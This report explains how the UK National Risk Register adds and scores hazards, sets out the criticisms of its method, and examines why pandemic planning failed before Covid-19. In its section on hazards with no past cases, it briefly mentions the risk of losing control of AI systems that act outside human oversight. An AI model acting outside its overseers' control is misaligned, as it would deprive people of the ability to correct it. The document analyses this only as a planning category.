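# How national risk registers add new technological hazards, and how quickly

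## What is a national risk register, and what is it for?

A national risk register is a government's list of the serious emergencies it plans for, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Typical entries include floods, pandemics, power cuts, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. The UK Cabinet Office has published the National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks and is intended for people whose work includes preparing for emergencies, whether in public bodies, companies or charities.

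The British system began as a response to three emergencies. Protesters blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, floods followed that autumn, and foot and mouth disease spread through the country's livestock in 2001. That year the government set up the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit for emergency planning. Parliament then passed the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risks in their area. Central government began its own confidential national assessment, and the public register grew out of it.

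### One entry: the loss of drinking water

The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* describes a scenario in which one or more treatment works in a region fail. Piped water suddenly stops or becomes unsafe to drink even after boiling. Schools, hospitals and prisons cannot work normally until the supply returns or someone brings water in. In the scenario, the network also has little capacity to reroute water from other works.

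The rest of the entry describes what the country would need. Water companies would send tankers, help one another and get an alternative supply to customers within 24 hours, starting with vulnerable people and places such as care homes. Local responders would coordinate the work, and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs would join them if the emergency needed a national response. Engineers would then reconnect households in stages.

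The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) scores the water scenario 5 out of 5 for impact, or "catastrophic", and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance of at least one such failure within five years. Only a pandemic has the same pair of scores. Eighteen months earlier, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gave the water risk an impact score of 1, or "minor". The government attributes the increase to further analysis, which found far heavier effects on essential services than it had expected. Scores reflect what analysts believe at the time, so they can move from one end of the scale to the other without a disaster occurring.

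### The worst plausible version

Each entry in the British register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible form of a risk after planners have set aside highly unlikely variations. It is not a forecast. According to internal guidance in the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk in enough detail for planners to work out its wider consequences and compare it with other risks.

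The 2025 entry on aviation collisions shows roughly how severe a scenario planners choose. They chose a collision between an airliner and a business jet over a large city, on the approach to an airport, that kills everyone aboard and others on the ground. They judged a collision between two airliners of the largest type less likely and included it as a variation. Another variation was a crash over a suburb or open country, with far fewer deaths.

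The register includes rare risks, such as a serious accident to a large passenger ship, which the government considers less than 0.2% likely over five years. Planners exclude only the most implausible versions of each risk, to keep preparations proportionate. A council that planned for an average flood would run out of boats in a bad one, but preparing for the worst physically possible flood would use up its whole budget.

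### Acute and chronic risks

The risks described so far are acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, are continuing challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The government then moved them to a separate process because it considered probabilities of little use for systemic, enduring problems. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without scoring them.

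In practice, the two kinds of risk affect each other. Climate change brings more of the weather that causes floods and wildfires, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. Departments must therefore show how chronic risks contribute to acute ones whenever they revise their assessments. The division matters for new technologies because they seldom arrive as a single event. Artificial intelligence, for example, is listed as a chronic risk.

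### From the classified assessment to the public list

The register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials first consult departments, the devolved governments, scientists, industry and academics on which risks to include. The department or agency responsible for assessing each risk, known as the risk owner, then works out a scenario with experts and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of specialists from inside and outside government challenge the results. The full assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*.

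The 2023 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* was the first public version to follow the structure, content and method of the classified one. In its foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised that the government would leave information out only for a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

Some of the gaps are visible. For the most sensitive risks, officials group several scenarios under one heading and plot their average scores. When the likelihood of "conventional attacks on infrastructure" fell from 4 to 3 in 2025, readers outside government could not tell from the chart which targets had become safer. The same edition kept its entry on malicious drones but dropped the accompanying chart.

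### Consequences before causes

The 95 entries leave out many things that could go wrong, and the government does not claim that the list is complete. For the NSRA, officials choose risks that represent the wider range and that together produce the consequences most emergencies share: many deaths and injuries, contaminated surroundings, and the loss of power, water or hospital care. The government then builds general capabilities, such as stockpiles and specialist response teams, to deal with those consequences whatever their cause.

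For example, burst pipes and extreme weather can both cut off the water supply, and the Cabinet Office notes that the response would be broadly the same. A national power failure would also disrupt water, along with sewage, fuel and telephones, so a region that can distribute bottled water is partly prepared for a blackout.

Officials add a further scenario to an existing risk only if it would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. Planners may therefore consider a new technology that could cause a familiar kind of blackout to be covered by an existing entry.

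The government does not apply the principle strictly. The 2026 edition has a separate entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, in which malware leaves a water company unable to monitor or control its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the attack's likelihood as 5–25% and its impact as "moderate", two steps below the accidental failure. Both events cut off the water supply, but the company needs different people to prevent and recover from an attack than it does for an accident.

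Combinations of emergencies are a weak point. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained in *Are we ready?* that current plans deal with a power cut, a cyber attack or a biochemical hazard, but not with several emergencies at once or with one that sets off the next. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had made a similar criticism of the 2023 register, asking what would happen if an attack on a NATO member coincided with crippling cyber attacks on the electricity and telephone networks and the release of a biological agent in London. Since then, the Cabinet Office has mapped existing plans against cascading failures to find the gaps, according to the UK Government's update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. This improves the plans behind the register, but the published register still lists risks one at a time.

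### Who uses it

Much of the planning happens locally. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. The forums use the classified NSRA as well as the public register, and each writes a community risk register for its area. Cumbria gives priority to fuel deliveries for rural communities, Gloucestershire to the cyber security of local services, and Surrey to Heathrow, Gatwick and the M25.

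In London, local bodies adapt the national list in two more stages. The London Resilience Partnership works out what the national risks would mean for the capital, and a borough group then works out what the London risks would mean for its borough, as in the Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*. A hazard added to the national register therefore goes through both stages before it reaches the local staff who would respond to it.

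Businesses can read the public version of the register. The government suggests that they work out the minimum amount of water a site needs, check that critical sites have working backup generators, and plan for long staff absences in a pandemic. Professional bodies also publicise the register to business continuity managers. Three weeks after the 2026 edition appeared, the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reported that water failure and a pandemic now head the list. The register is not aimed at households, which the government directs to a separate website, GOV.UK/Prepare.

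### How a threat assessment differs

Intelligence agencies produce a different document, the threat assessment, which describes who wants to do harm, what they are able to do, and how that is changing. It usually gives judgements in words rather than numerical scores. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment, "almost certainly represents the most likely disruptive threat" to the civil nuclear sector, as the news site The Record reported. An operator can learn from this what to guard against, but needs a register to learn how long the power might be off, how many people might need shelter, and what help the response would require.

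The register does use intelligence about adversaries. To score a malicious risk, the responsible department assesses the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then converts the result into a percentage so that a terrorist attack and a flood can appear on the same chart. But much of the register covers risks that involve no adversary, such as earthquakes, which a report on adversaries would leave out.

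### What follows from a listing

A listed hazard has an owner, which must do more than assess it. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject must also make sure that plans exist for response and recovery. For a national power failure, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads from assessment to recovery, a government speaker told Parliament in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th June 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot always find out which department owns a risk, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for the register to name a responsible department or team for each one.

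The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local forums use the assessment to write plans and build up the means to carry them out. The Cabinet Office has also written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it would take over the lead. The government also rehearses its response to some risks, and has now held the largest national pandemic exercise in the country's history.

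Adding a hazard to the register does not come with a budget, though funding may follow. The National Audit Office notes that the government has invested in forecasting severe space weather, the solar storms that can disrupt power grids and satellites, since it put the hazard on the register in 2011. But according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the Lords committee was still asking for "sustainable funding" and a statutory footing for the local forums in November 2026, eighteen years after the first public register.

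Listing a risk also does not guarantee that people will have the entry to hand when the emergency comes. In a June 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the MP Polly Billington asked where the energy crisis in the Strait of Hormuz sat on the register. The minister, James Frith, promised to come back to her on specifics. The edition then in force had an entry for disruption to global oil trade routes, and the government had raised that risk's likelihood score the year before.

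## What must a hazard show before it is listed?

A new hazard reaches the British register through a government department or agency. Under the 2019 guidance in the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a department that wanted to add a risk to the NSRA had to write a rationale and refer to original sources. The evidence could be a lesson from an emergency or exercise in Britain or abroad, new research, or a change in the country's vulnerability, such as an attacker gaining a new capability. The guidance described no route for a university or company to propose a risk itself.

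The proposal went to the Risk Assessment Steering Group, a cross-government committee of officials chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. The group considered whether the scenario would have consequences that no other listed risk had. A scenario with similar consequences to listed risks could still merit listing if it was much more likely than they were. The group also considered where the risk would fall on the chart of likelihood and impact, and what that would mean for emergency planning.

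Officials kept proposals that fell short "under review" and returned to them later. Some hazards would do too little harm to challenge central government, were too unlikely, or resembled a more probable risk. Others were described too specifically for anyone to complete the assessment. Another reason in the guidance was that there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". So a hazard could stay off the list even if nobody had judged it mild or improbable.

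### The entry threshold

A listed risk must be able to do substantial harm to the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level, according to the UK Government's 2025 edition of the risk register. The Cabinet Office used the same wording in 2023. The published test sets no minimum likelihood.

Officials have used a minimum internally, however. The Cabinet Office (2024), in guidance that dates from about 2016 and that the Covid inquiry later published, required an accident or natural hazard to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. The 2019 guidance asked for a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. The two figures look different but describe the same danger, since five years at 1 in 100,000 add up to about 1 in 20,000. (The 2019 authors also made a slip. They converted 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is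 0.001%.)

Neither version set a numerical threshold for malicious risks. Departments needed credible intelligence that potential attackers had the intent and the capability to carry out the scenario, and in 2019 they also needed evidence that the country was vulnerable to it.

Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, confirmed to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that a hazard had to meet a minimum likelihood to be listed (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). He described a large meteor strike as "right at the cusp". It would clearly be serious, but officials left it out because they could do little to assess it or plan for it. The 2025 edition and the 2026 guide give no numerical minimum, so outside readers cannot tell whether officials still apply one.

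Few of the dangers that worry specialists would fall below a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. For a new technology, the harder requirement is the evidence. In 2019 a department had to show both that the probability was at least that high and that there was a credible possibility of the event within two years. A dangerous capability expected in four years would have failed this test, even if everyone agreed with the forecast.

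### Scoring likelihood

Once officials accept a risk, its owner estimates the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once within the assessment window. For accidents, natural hazards and other non-malicious risks, the window is five years and the owner bases the estimate on data, modelling and expert analysis. Flooding suits this approach because hydrologists have long records of how often rivers reach a given height.

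The window for malicious risks is two years. The UK Government's 2026 guide explains that such threats can change much more quickly. Analysts reduce their judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability to one percentage. For both kinds of risk, the owner then converts the percentage into a score:

| Score | Chance of at least one occurrence within the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
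| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Each of the three middle bands covers a fivefold range. The top band starts at only 25% because the government regards everything in the assessment as fairly unlikely.

Officials began giving malicious risks percentages only recently. Around 2016, they gave natural hazards and accidents a percentage but rated threats on a separate scale of "plausibility". The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for terrorists' intent and capability, another unit did the same for cyber attackers, and a third body usually scored vulnerability. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) combined two earlier assessments so that readers could compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly. Hargreaves told the Lords that local planners have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that having two registers with different methods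 had made them harder to compare.

Comparing risks directly requires more precise probabilities than intelligence analysts normally give. Their standard vocabulary, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, defines "remote chance" as anything from 0 to 5%, which covers scores 1, 2 and 3 on the register's scale. If an analyst calls an attack a remote chance, the risk owner can't tell from that phrase which of the three scores to choose, even though an attack scored 3 can be more than twenty times as likely as one scored 1.

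### The same danger with two scores

Because the two windows differ in length, an attack and an accident that are equally likely in a given year can also sit in different columns of the chart. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 2% gives 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, over two years, which scores 3. Over five years it gives 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which scores 4.

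The mismatch is common. Converting the published bands into constant yearly chances gives these ranges:

| Score | Malicious risk (two-year window) | Other risk (five-year window) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% a year | Under 0.04% a year |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 2.5–13% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | Over 13% | Over 5.6% |

A yearly chance between 1% and 2.5% scores 3 for an attack and 4 for an accident. Between 5.6% and 13%, an attack scores 4 and an accident 5. The accidental loss of drinking water and the cyber attack on water infrastructure are both listed with a likelihood of 5–25%, but that likelihood covers two years for the attack and five for the accident. At the same point in the band, the attack is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any given year.

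Real dangers change over time, and a short assessment window hides growth. Suppose an attack has a 0.6% chance of happening this year, and that chance doubles annually. Over two years the total is 1.8%, which scores 3. A steady 0.6% a year would also score 3. Over five years the growing danger reaches 17.5% and scores 4, while the steady one reaches only 3% and still scores 3. The two-year score does not show that the first danger is growing, so officials have to notice the growth some other way and rescore the risk in time.

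Lord Rees, an astronomer who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of extreme risks, raised this problem with Hargreaves in 2020. By then the government had replaced its five-year window with a two-year one for every risk, which surprised Rees because biological and cyber dangers were likely to grow for a decade or two. Hargreaves replied that uncertainty increases the further ahead one looks and that planners need specific scenarios. Most preparations can also improve a great deal within two years, and risk owners describe longer trends in the text. Rees pointed out that protective clothing can be stored for ten years. The government has since returned to five years for non-malicious risks such as floods and accidents, but Rees's objection still applies to attacks.

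### Scoring impact

The owner scores the harm in seven areas, each from 0 to 5:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter
- behaviour, including public outrage and changes in what people do
- essential services, such as transport, health care, water, energy and telecommunications
- the economy, including lost working hours
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the border
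- international effects, such as damage to the country's relations abroad

The 2025 edition gives example bands for some of the harms:

| Score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

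Each step up the scale represents about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. The bands for casualties are about twice as high as those for deaths.

The government has not published the rule for combining the seven scores into one. In 2019 departments filled in a spreadsheet and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat calculated the overall score. The 2025 edition describes that score as a combination of the seven, whereas the 2026 guide calls it "driven by the most severe consequences". The difference could matter a good deal for a new technology. A failure that stopped card payments for a week would hurt the economy badly but kill few people, so it would score lower under an average than under a rule based on the worst harms.

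The scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million get the same score for deaths. Risk owners concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. These choices are reasonable for deciding how many mortuary places or water tankers the country needs, but less useful for deciding which of two catastrophes deserves more effort to prevent.

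Under the 2019 guidance, planners could divide the scored risks on the chart into red, amber, yellow and green. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while general preparations for common consequences could cover the others.

### Hazards with no past cases

A hazard that has never happened is hard to place on the likelihood scale but not on the impact scale, since engineers can work out what would follow if a control system failed.

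A disaster-free record is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Suppose a technology has been in use for twenty years without a disaster, and that the yearly chance of one has been constant. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any chance up to about 14% a year, or 53% over five years, so every likelihood score from 1 to 5 remains possible. Officials would need about 290 years without a disaster to rule out a score of 4 or 5 from experience alone, and roughly 7,500 to establish a score of 1. Few technologies keep the same risk for even five years, so a new technology's record is even weaker evidence.

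When a hazard has no recent precedent, officials must rely on evidence other than historical data. Asked about such hazards, including artificial intelligence, Hargreaves said that all of the roughly 130 scenarios in the 2019 assessment were plausible but that not all had happened before. Officials used historical data, trends, horizon scanning and conversations with academics, and relied more on intelligence for malicious risks. Hargreaves conceded that there was "probably a tendency to think about what has happened before".

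The two routes into the assessment, one for attacks and one for accidents, require different evidence for a new hazard. For an attack that has never happened before, a department can point to a group that wants to do harm, a tool that works and a target with a known weakness. For an accident, it needs a probability from a model or from experts. A new technology may therefore appear first as something that criminals or hostile states might use, even where specialists worry just as much about accidents. Loss of control of AI, in which systems act outside human oversight, does not clearly fit either route.

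Experts can estimate a score when records can't supply one. The government gives each likelihood and impact score a confidence rating, which takes account of the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the answer. On a risk's own page in the register, lines extending from the plotted dot show the uncertainty. The combined chart of all the risks has only numbers in boxes, so a score of 3 based on a century of river measurements looks the same as a 3 based on a dozen experts' best guesses.

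Around 2016, the officials instead gave each risk an upper and a lower range, meaning a worse but rarer version of the event and a milder but more frequent one. Planners could see how floods vary in size, but not how much the forecasters knew, which is more useful for a new hazard. A department can list a poorly understood risk honestly if it is willing to publish wide uncertainty bars around its estimate. Nothing in the published method prevents this, although the older practice was to hold back risks with too little evidence.

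### Blagden's criticism and the official case

David Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, accepted that weighing severity against likelihood is useful, but identified nine limitations and concluded that the British assessment would remain flawed until the government dealt with them. He was writing about an earlier exercise, also called the NSRA. According to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials produced that version by extending the classified civil assessment to cover twenty years and events overseas, then placing the most important risks in three tiers. The 2019 merger replaced that version, so some of what Blagden criticised has changed.

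In January 2021 the same Lords committee asked Blagden which flaws were the most serious, and he began with political incentives (Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He argued that officials add entries or widen existing ones because nobody in government wants to be proved wrong by missing a risk, and that a list that includes everything sets no priorities. The 2015 assessment, for example, had a category called "instability overseas", which could cover almost anything.

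Publication is also a problem because governments dislike naming hostile countries in public. The 2010 assessment named none and presented Russia as a diplomatic and commercial partner. The events in Ukraine then shocked Whitehall.

Blagden also complained that single categories covered events of very different size. "Terrorism" could mean the murder of one soldier in a London street or a nuclear attack on a city. Some categories were different kinds of thing. A cyber attack is a means of doing harm, while a war is a state of relations between countries, and he called the comparison "apples and elephants". The categories also overlapped. The assessment placed international military conflict in the top tier and chemical, biological or nuclear attack in the second, although the worst outcome of a war would be such an attack.

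He worried more broadly that officials declare the world uncertain and then make firm judgements about what it will do, which ministers can use to justify small stockpiles and lean services. The House of Commons Defence Committee had made a related criticism of the tiers, calling the method flawed for "assuming that the probability of potential threats becoming actual ones can reliably be predicted", as Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’* reported.

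In making the official case for a common method, Hargreaves said that until 2005 officials could hold a meeting at which everyone would "empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation", and plans were based on the fears and prejudices of those present. Under a common method, departments must produce evidence, and ministers can see the risks side by side. Ministers then decide how much to spend on each one, a choice Hargreaves regarded as properly political. He said the assessment itself was free of political interference and that other governments considered it a gold standard.

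The 2019 foreword more modestly advised readers to concentrate on the planning that follows from the risks rather than on their exact positions on the chart. This is a fair answer to the charge of false precision if readers follow the advice, but dividing the chart into 25 boxes encourages them to focus on exact positions.

### Which criticisms still apply

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method. The Academy advised it to put less weight on likelihood and more on impact and preparedness, to consider several scenarios for each risk, and to review risks when circumstances required it rather than at fixed intervals. The government adopted many of the recommendations in its next assessment, though likelihood is still one of the two axes. The NSRA has since become a "dynamic" process, in which officials can update or add a risk at any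 time.

The complaint that the categories are too large mostly no longer applies. The 2025 edition separates explosive attacks from marauding ones and divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into three sizes. It also lists most cyber attacks by target, such as gas, electricity or a retail bank, which partly treats them as a means of causing harm. However, officials publish averages for the most sensitive groups, which brings back part of the problem.

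Progress on hostile states has been slower. The register now has a theme called "state threats", and the 2026 edition adds a risk of interference in democracy. But in 2025 Russia was the only foreign country named in an entry's title, and that entry was about gas supplies. Blagden had told the Lords that the register contained conspicuously little about war. It now has entries for an attack on a NATO ally and a conventional attack on the UK, but the government plotted neither on the chart, so readers still cannot compare them with risks such as flooding.

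The scoring of interactions between risks has hardly changed. Since at least 2016, risk owners have had to note "linked" risks, which share a cause or set one another off, and "compound" risks, which make one another worse, but they still score one event at a time. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained about plans for single emergencies. Blagden and his fellow witnesses had made a similar complaint almost six years earlier.

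The evidence that political incentives lead officials to list risks to protect themselves is mixed. The public register had 38 risks in 2020. In January 2021, Ed Butler of Pool Re, an insurer of terrorism risks, suggested to the Lords that it would probably have 58 in five years, which he thought would be too many. It had 89 by 2023 and has 95 now. Much of the increase to 89 came from a decision to follow the classified assessment more closely. That assessment already contained around 130 risks in 2019, so the count alone is not evidence that officials were protecting themselves. The risks are also scored, which gives an order of priority that a plain list would not.

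The confidence ratings and published variations help guard against overconfidence. Yet until 2026 officials badly underrated the harm from losing the water supply, a service Britain has run for well over a century. Large corrections are likely to be more common for technologies that are only a few years old.

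## Why did a pandemic catch governments out when it was already on the list?

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him on his first day that it was "the government's highest risk". They estimated the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because the twentieth century had had three. Their reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Covid-19 reached Britain eighteen months after Hancock's appointment. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

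### A very large scenario and a very small one

The classified assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new disease other than influenza, and it was tiny by comparison:

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
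|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 version, the influenza scenario had about 4,000 times as many deaths as the scenario for the other disease. Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a toll between those of the two scenarios.

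The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) owned both risks. It based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, following advice from a committee on dangerous pathogens in February 2013. The committee had called such an event "likely" and "probable", but warned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact any further. The department used SARS as its only model anyway. Hallett considers this a significant error, because it implied to planners that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

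Officials also assumed that the influenza scenario represented every kind of pandemic. The register's usual approach, planning for consequences that different hazards share, works less well for diseases because two viruses that kill similar numbers of people can require different equipment. Britain had stockpiled influenza antivirals, which do nothing against a coronavirus, and it had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

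The assessments were also wrong about existing plans. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The inquiry did obtain a 2003 interim plan by the Health Protection Agency and a 2014 internal Public Health England document on MERS, another coronavirus. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England until 2020, said the agency had only ever planned for a few hundred cases.

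Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but faulted officials for leaving out a new virus that could spread as widely.

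### A pandemic that planners did not try to stop

The influenza scenario described a huge pandemic but left out all countermeasures because, according to the 2019 assessment, their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. The emerging-disease scenario described a small outbreak and assumed that basic contact tracing would end it. Neither scenario prompted planners to work out how to trace the contacts of thousands of new patients a day, or what it would cost to close the schools.

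Hancock called the assumption that a pandemic would run its course a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed. An unmitigated scenario helps with such a plan because hospitals and mortuaries can use it to prepare for the heaviest load they might face, but it leaves out what a government would gain by acting early.

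In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that officials used the risk assessment "fairly effectively" for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for decisions about prevention. He repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment decided that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable but should not make the document less agile.

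Because the risk assessments left out countermeasures, they also left out the harm those measures might do. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic planning noted that the assessments still contained no full analysis of measures such as lockdowns. Lockdown was part of the reason GDP fell 25% between February and April 2020.

### Why so few people objected

Many of the inquiry's witnesses, including Cameron, Whitty and the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt, blamed groupthink. Two rejected the idea, one of them Jenny Harries, who headed the UK Health Security Agency. Hallett found that groupthink among ministers, officials and scientists was partly responsible, but added that the word only describes an outcome and that somebody has to explain how it came about.

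The scientists' evidence suggests a fairly mundane explanation: DHSC set their agendas. Peter Horby chaired NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses. He said the department largely commissioned the content of its meetings and did not expect members to look beyond it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist in the group, said these tasks filled the agenda and left no time for viruses other than influenza. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it to plan for any pandemic other than influenza.

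Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair of NERVTAG, thought that an advisory committee should answer only the questions put to it. Whitty preferred that advisers spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own, and Hallett agreed with him. Van-Tam's approach produces advice that somebody wants, but it relies on officials knowing which questions to ask, and in this case they did not.

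Groups of outside experts did formally review and challenge the assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, though members of the behavioural science group had little say in what they examined. In the foreword to the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office thanked experts from academia and industry for their "evidence and challenge" and called the British approach to emergencies "world-leading". The Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, put the UK second that year. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the index had proved a very poor guide to how countries fared in a real pandemic.

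### Germany had imagined a coronavirus

German officials had already written the scenario that Britain lacked. The federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), a report to parliament, analysed in detail a flood caused by melting snow and a pandemic of "Modi-SARS", an invented virus with realistic properties. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work on the virus. Modi-SARS was designed as a relative of SARS partly because the original had quickly pushed very different health systems to their limits in 2003.

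Germany's risk analysts used the same reasonable worst-case method as the British and arrived at a far more severe scenario. The virus spreads from Asia and sweeps through Germany in three waves over three years, with no vaccine until the end of that period. About one patient in ten dies, and at least 7.5 million people die in a country of some 80 million. The analysts rated the scenario "bedingt wahrscheinlich", or conditionally likely, meaning they expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years. They also considered possible official measures, including quarantine, school closures and the cancellation of large events.

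The forecast of deaths was much too high, but this public document described the right kind of virus and the right kind of response seven years before the pandemic.

The German federal government presented the analysis as a sober technical stocktaking. It said that the results did not rank the scenarios or prejudge any political decision about precautions, and that the responsible federal and state authorities would have to evaluate the risks afterwards. In Germany the federal government protects civilians in war, while the sixteen states are responsible for peacetime disasters. The report therefore reached parliament without any single body being assigned to act on it.

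The German federal government (Bundesregierung) returned to its earlier analyses in *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019), nine months before the country's first Covid-19 case. Hospitals and surgeries still ran short of masks in spring 2020. That year, members of parliament from the left-wing party Die Linke asked what the government had concluded from Modi-SARS, according to the government's published answer. The government was still answering questions on the subject in November 2020.

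Germany's experience weakens any claim that a better scenario would have been enough to prepare Britain. The German assessment gave planners a good description of a new disease, where the British one had misled them, but it left acting on that description to others.

### The British reply

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, rather than relying on a single worst case. She said they should consider prevention as well as consequences, and take account of the country's ability to respond. She also recommended bringing in "red teams" from outside the civil service to find faults in plans and advice.

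The UK government replied in January 2025 that it had created a single Cabinet committee for resilience, opened the risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. It had already changed its scenarios in 2022, when the classified assessment replaced pandemic influenza with a more general pandemic. Hallett welcomed that change but considered it unfinished.

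Officials kept a separate scenario for emerging diseases. In the version written after Covid-19, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, up to ten infected people enter the country before border measures begin. The outbreak grows to as many as 2,000 cases, of whom a quarter die, and officials may have to trace 200,000 contacts. If containment fails, the scenario refers planners to the separate pandemic risk, so the large and small scenarios are now connected. However, patients in the scenario still have visible symptoms before or when they become infectious. Covid-19 often spread from people who felt well, which is one reason contact tracing struggled to contain it.

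### Planning for "disease X"

In the 2026 register, the UK Government plans for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". It expects that the impact would be catastrophic, puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, gives more detail from the register's 2025 edition, in which an unmitigated respiratory pandemic puts 1.34 million people in hospital and kills 840,000.

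The government has removed influenza from the title, but the figures suggest that it has kept the influenza scenario and adjusted it for population growth. Half the population is about 33.5 million people, and 840,000 deaths are 2.5% of them. The proportion was the same in the influenza scenarios of 2019 (820,000 deaths among 32.8 million people) and 2016 (750,000 among 30 million). The likelihood is also consistent with the old estimate, since a 3% chance each year adds up to about 14% over five years.

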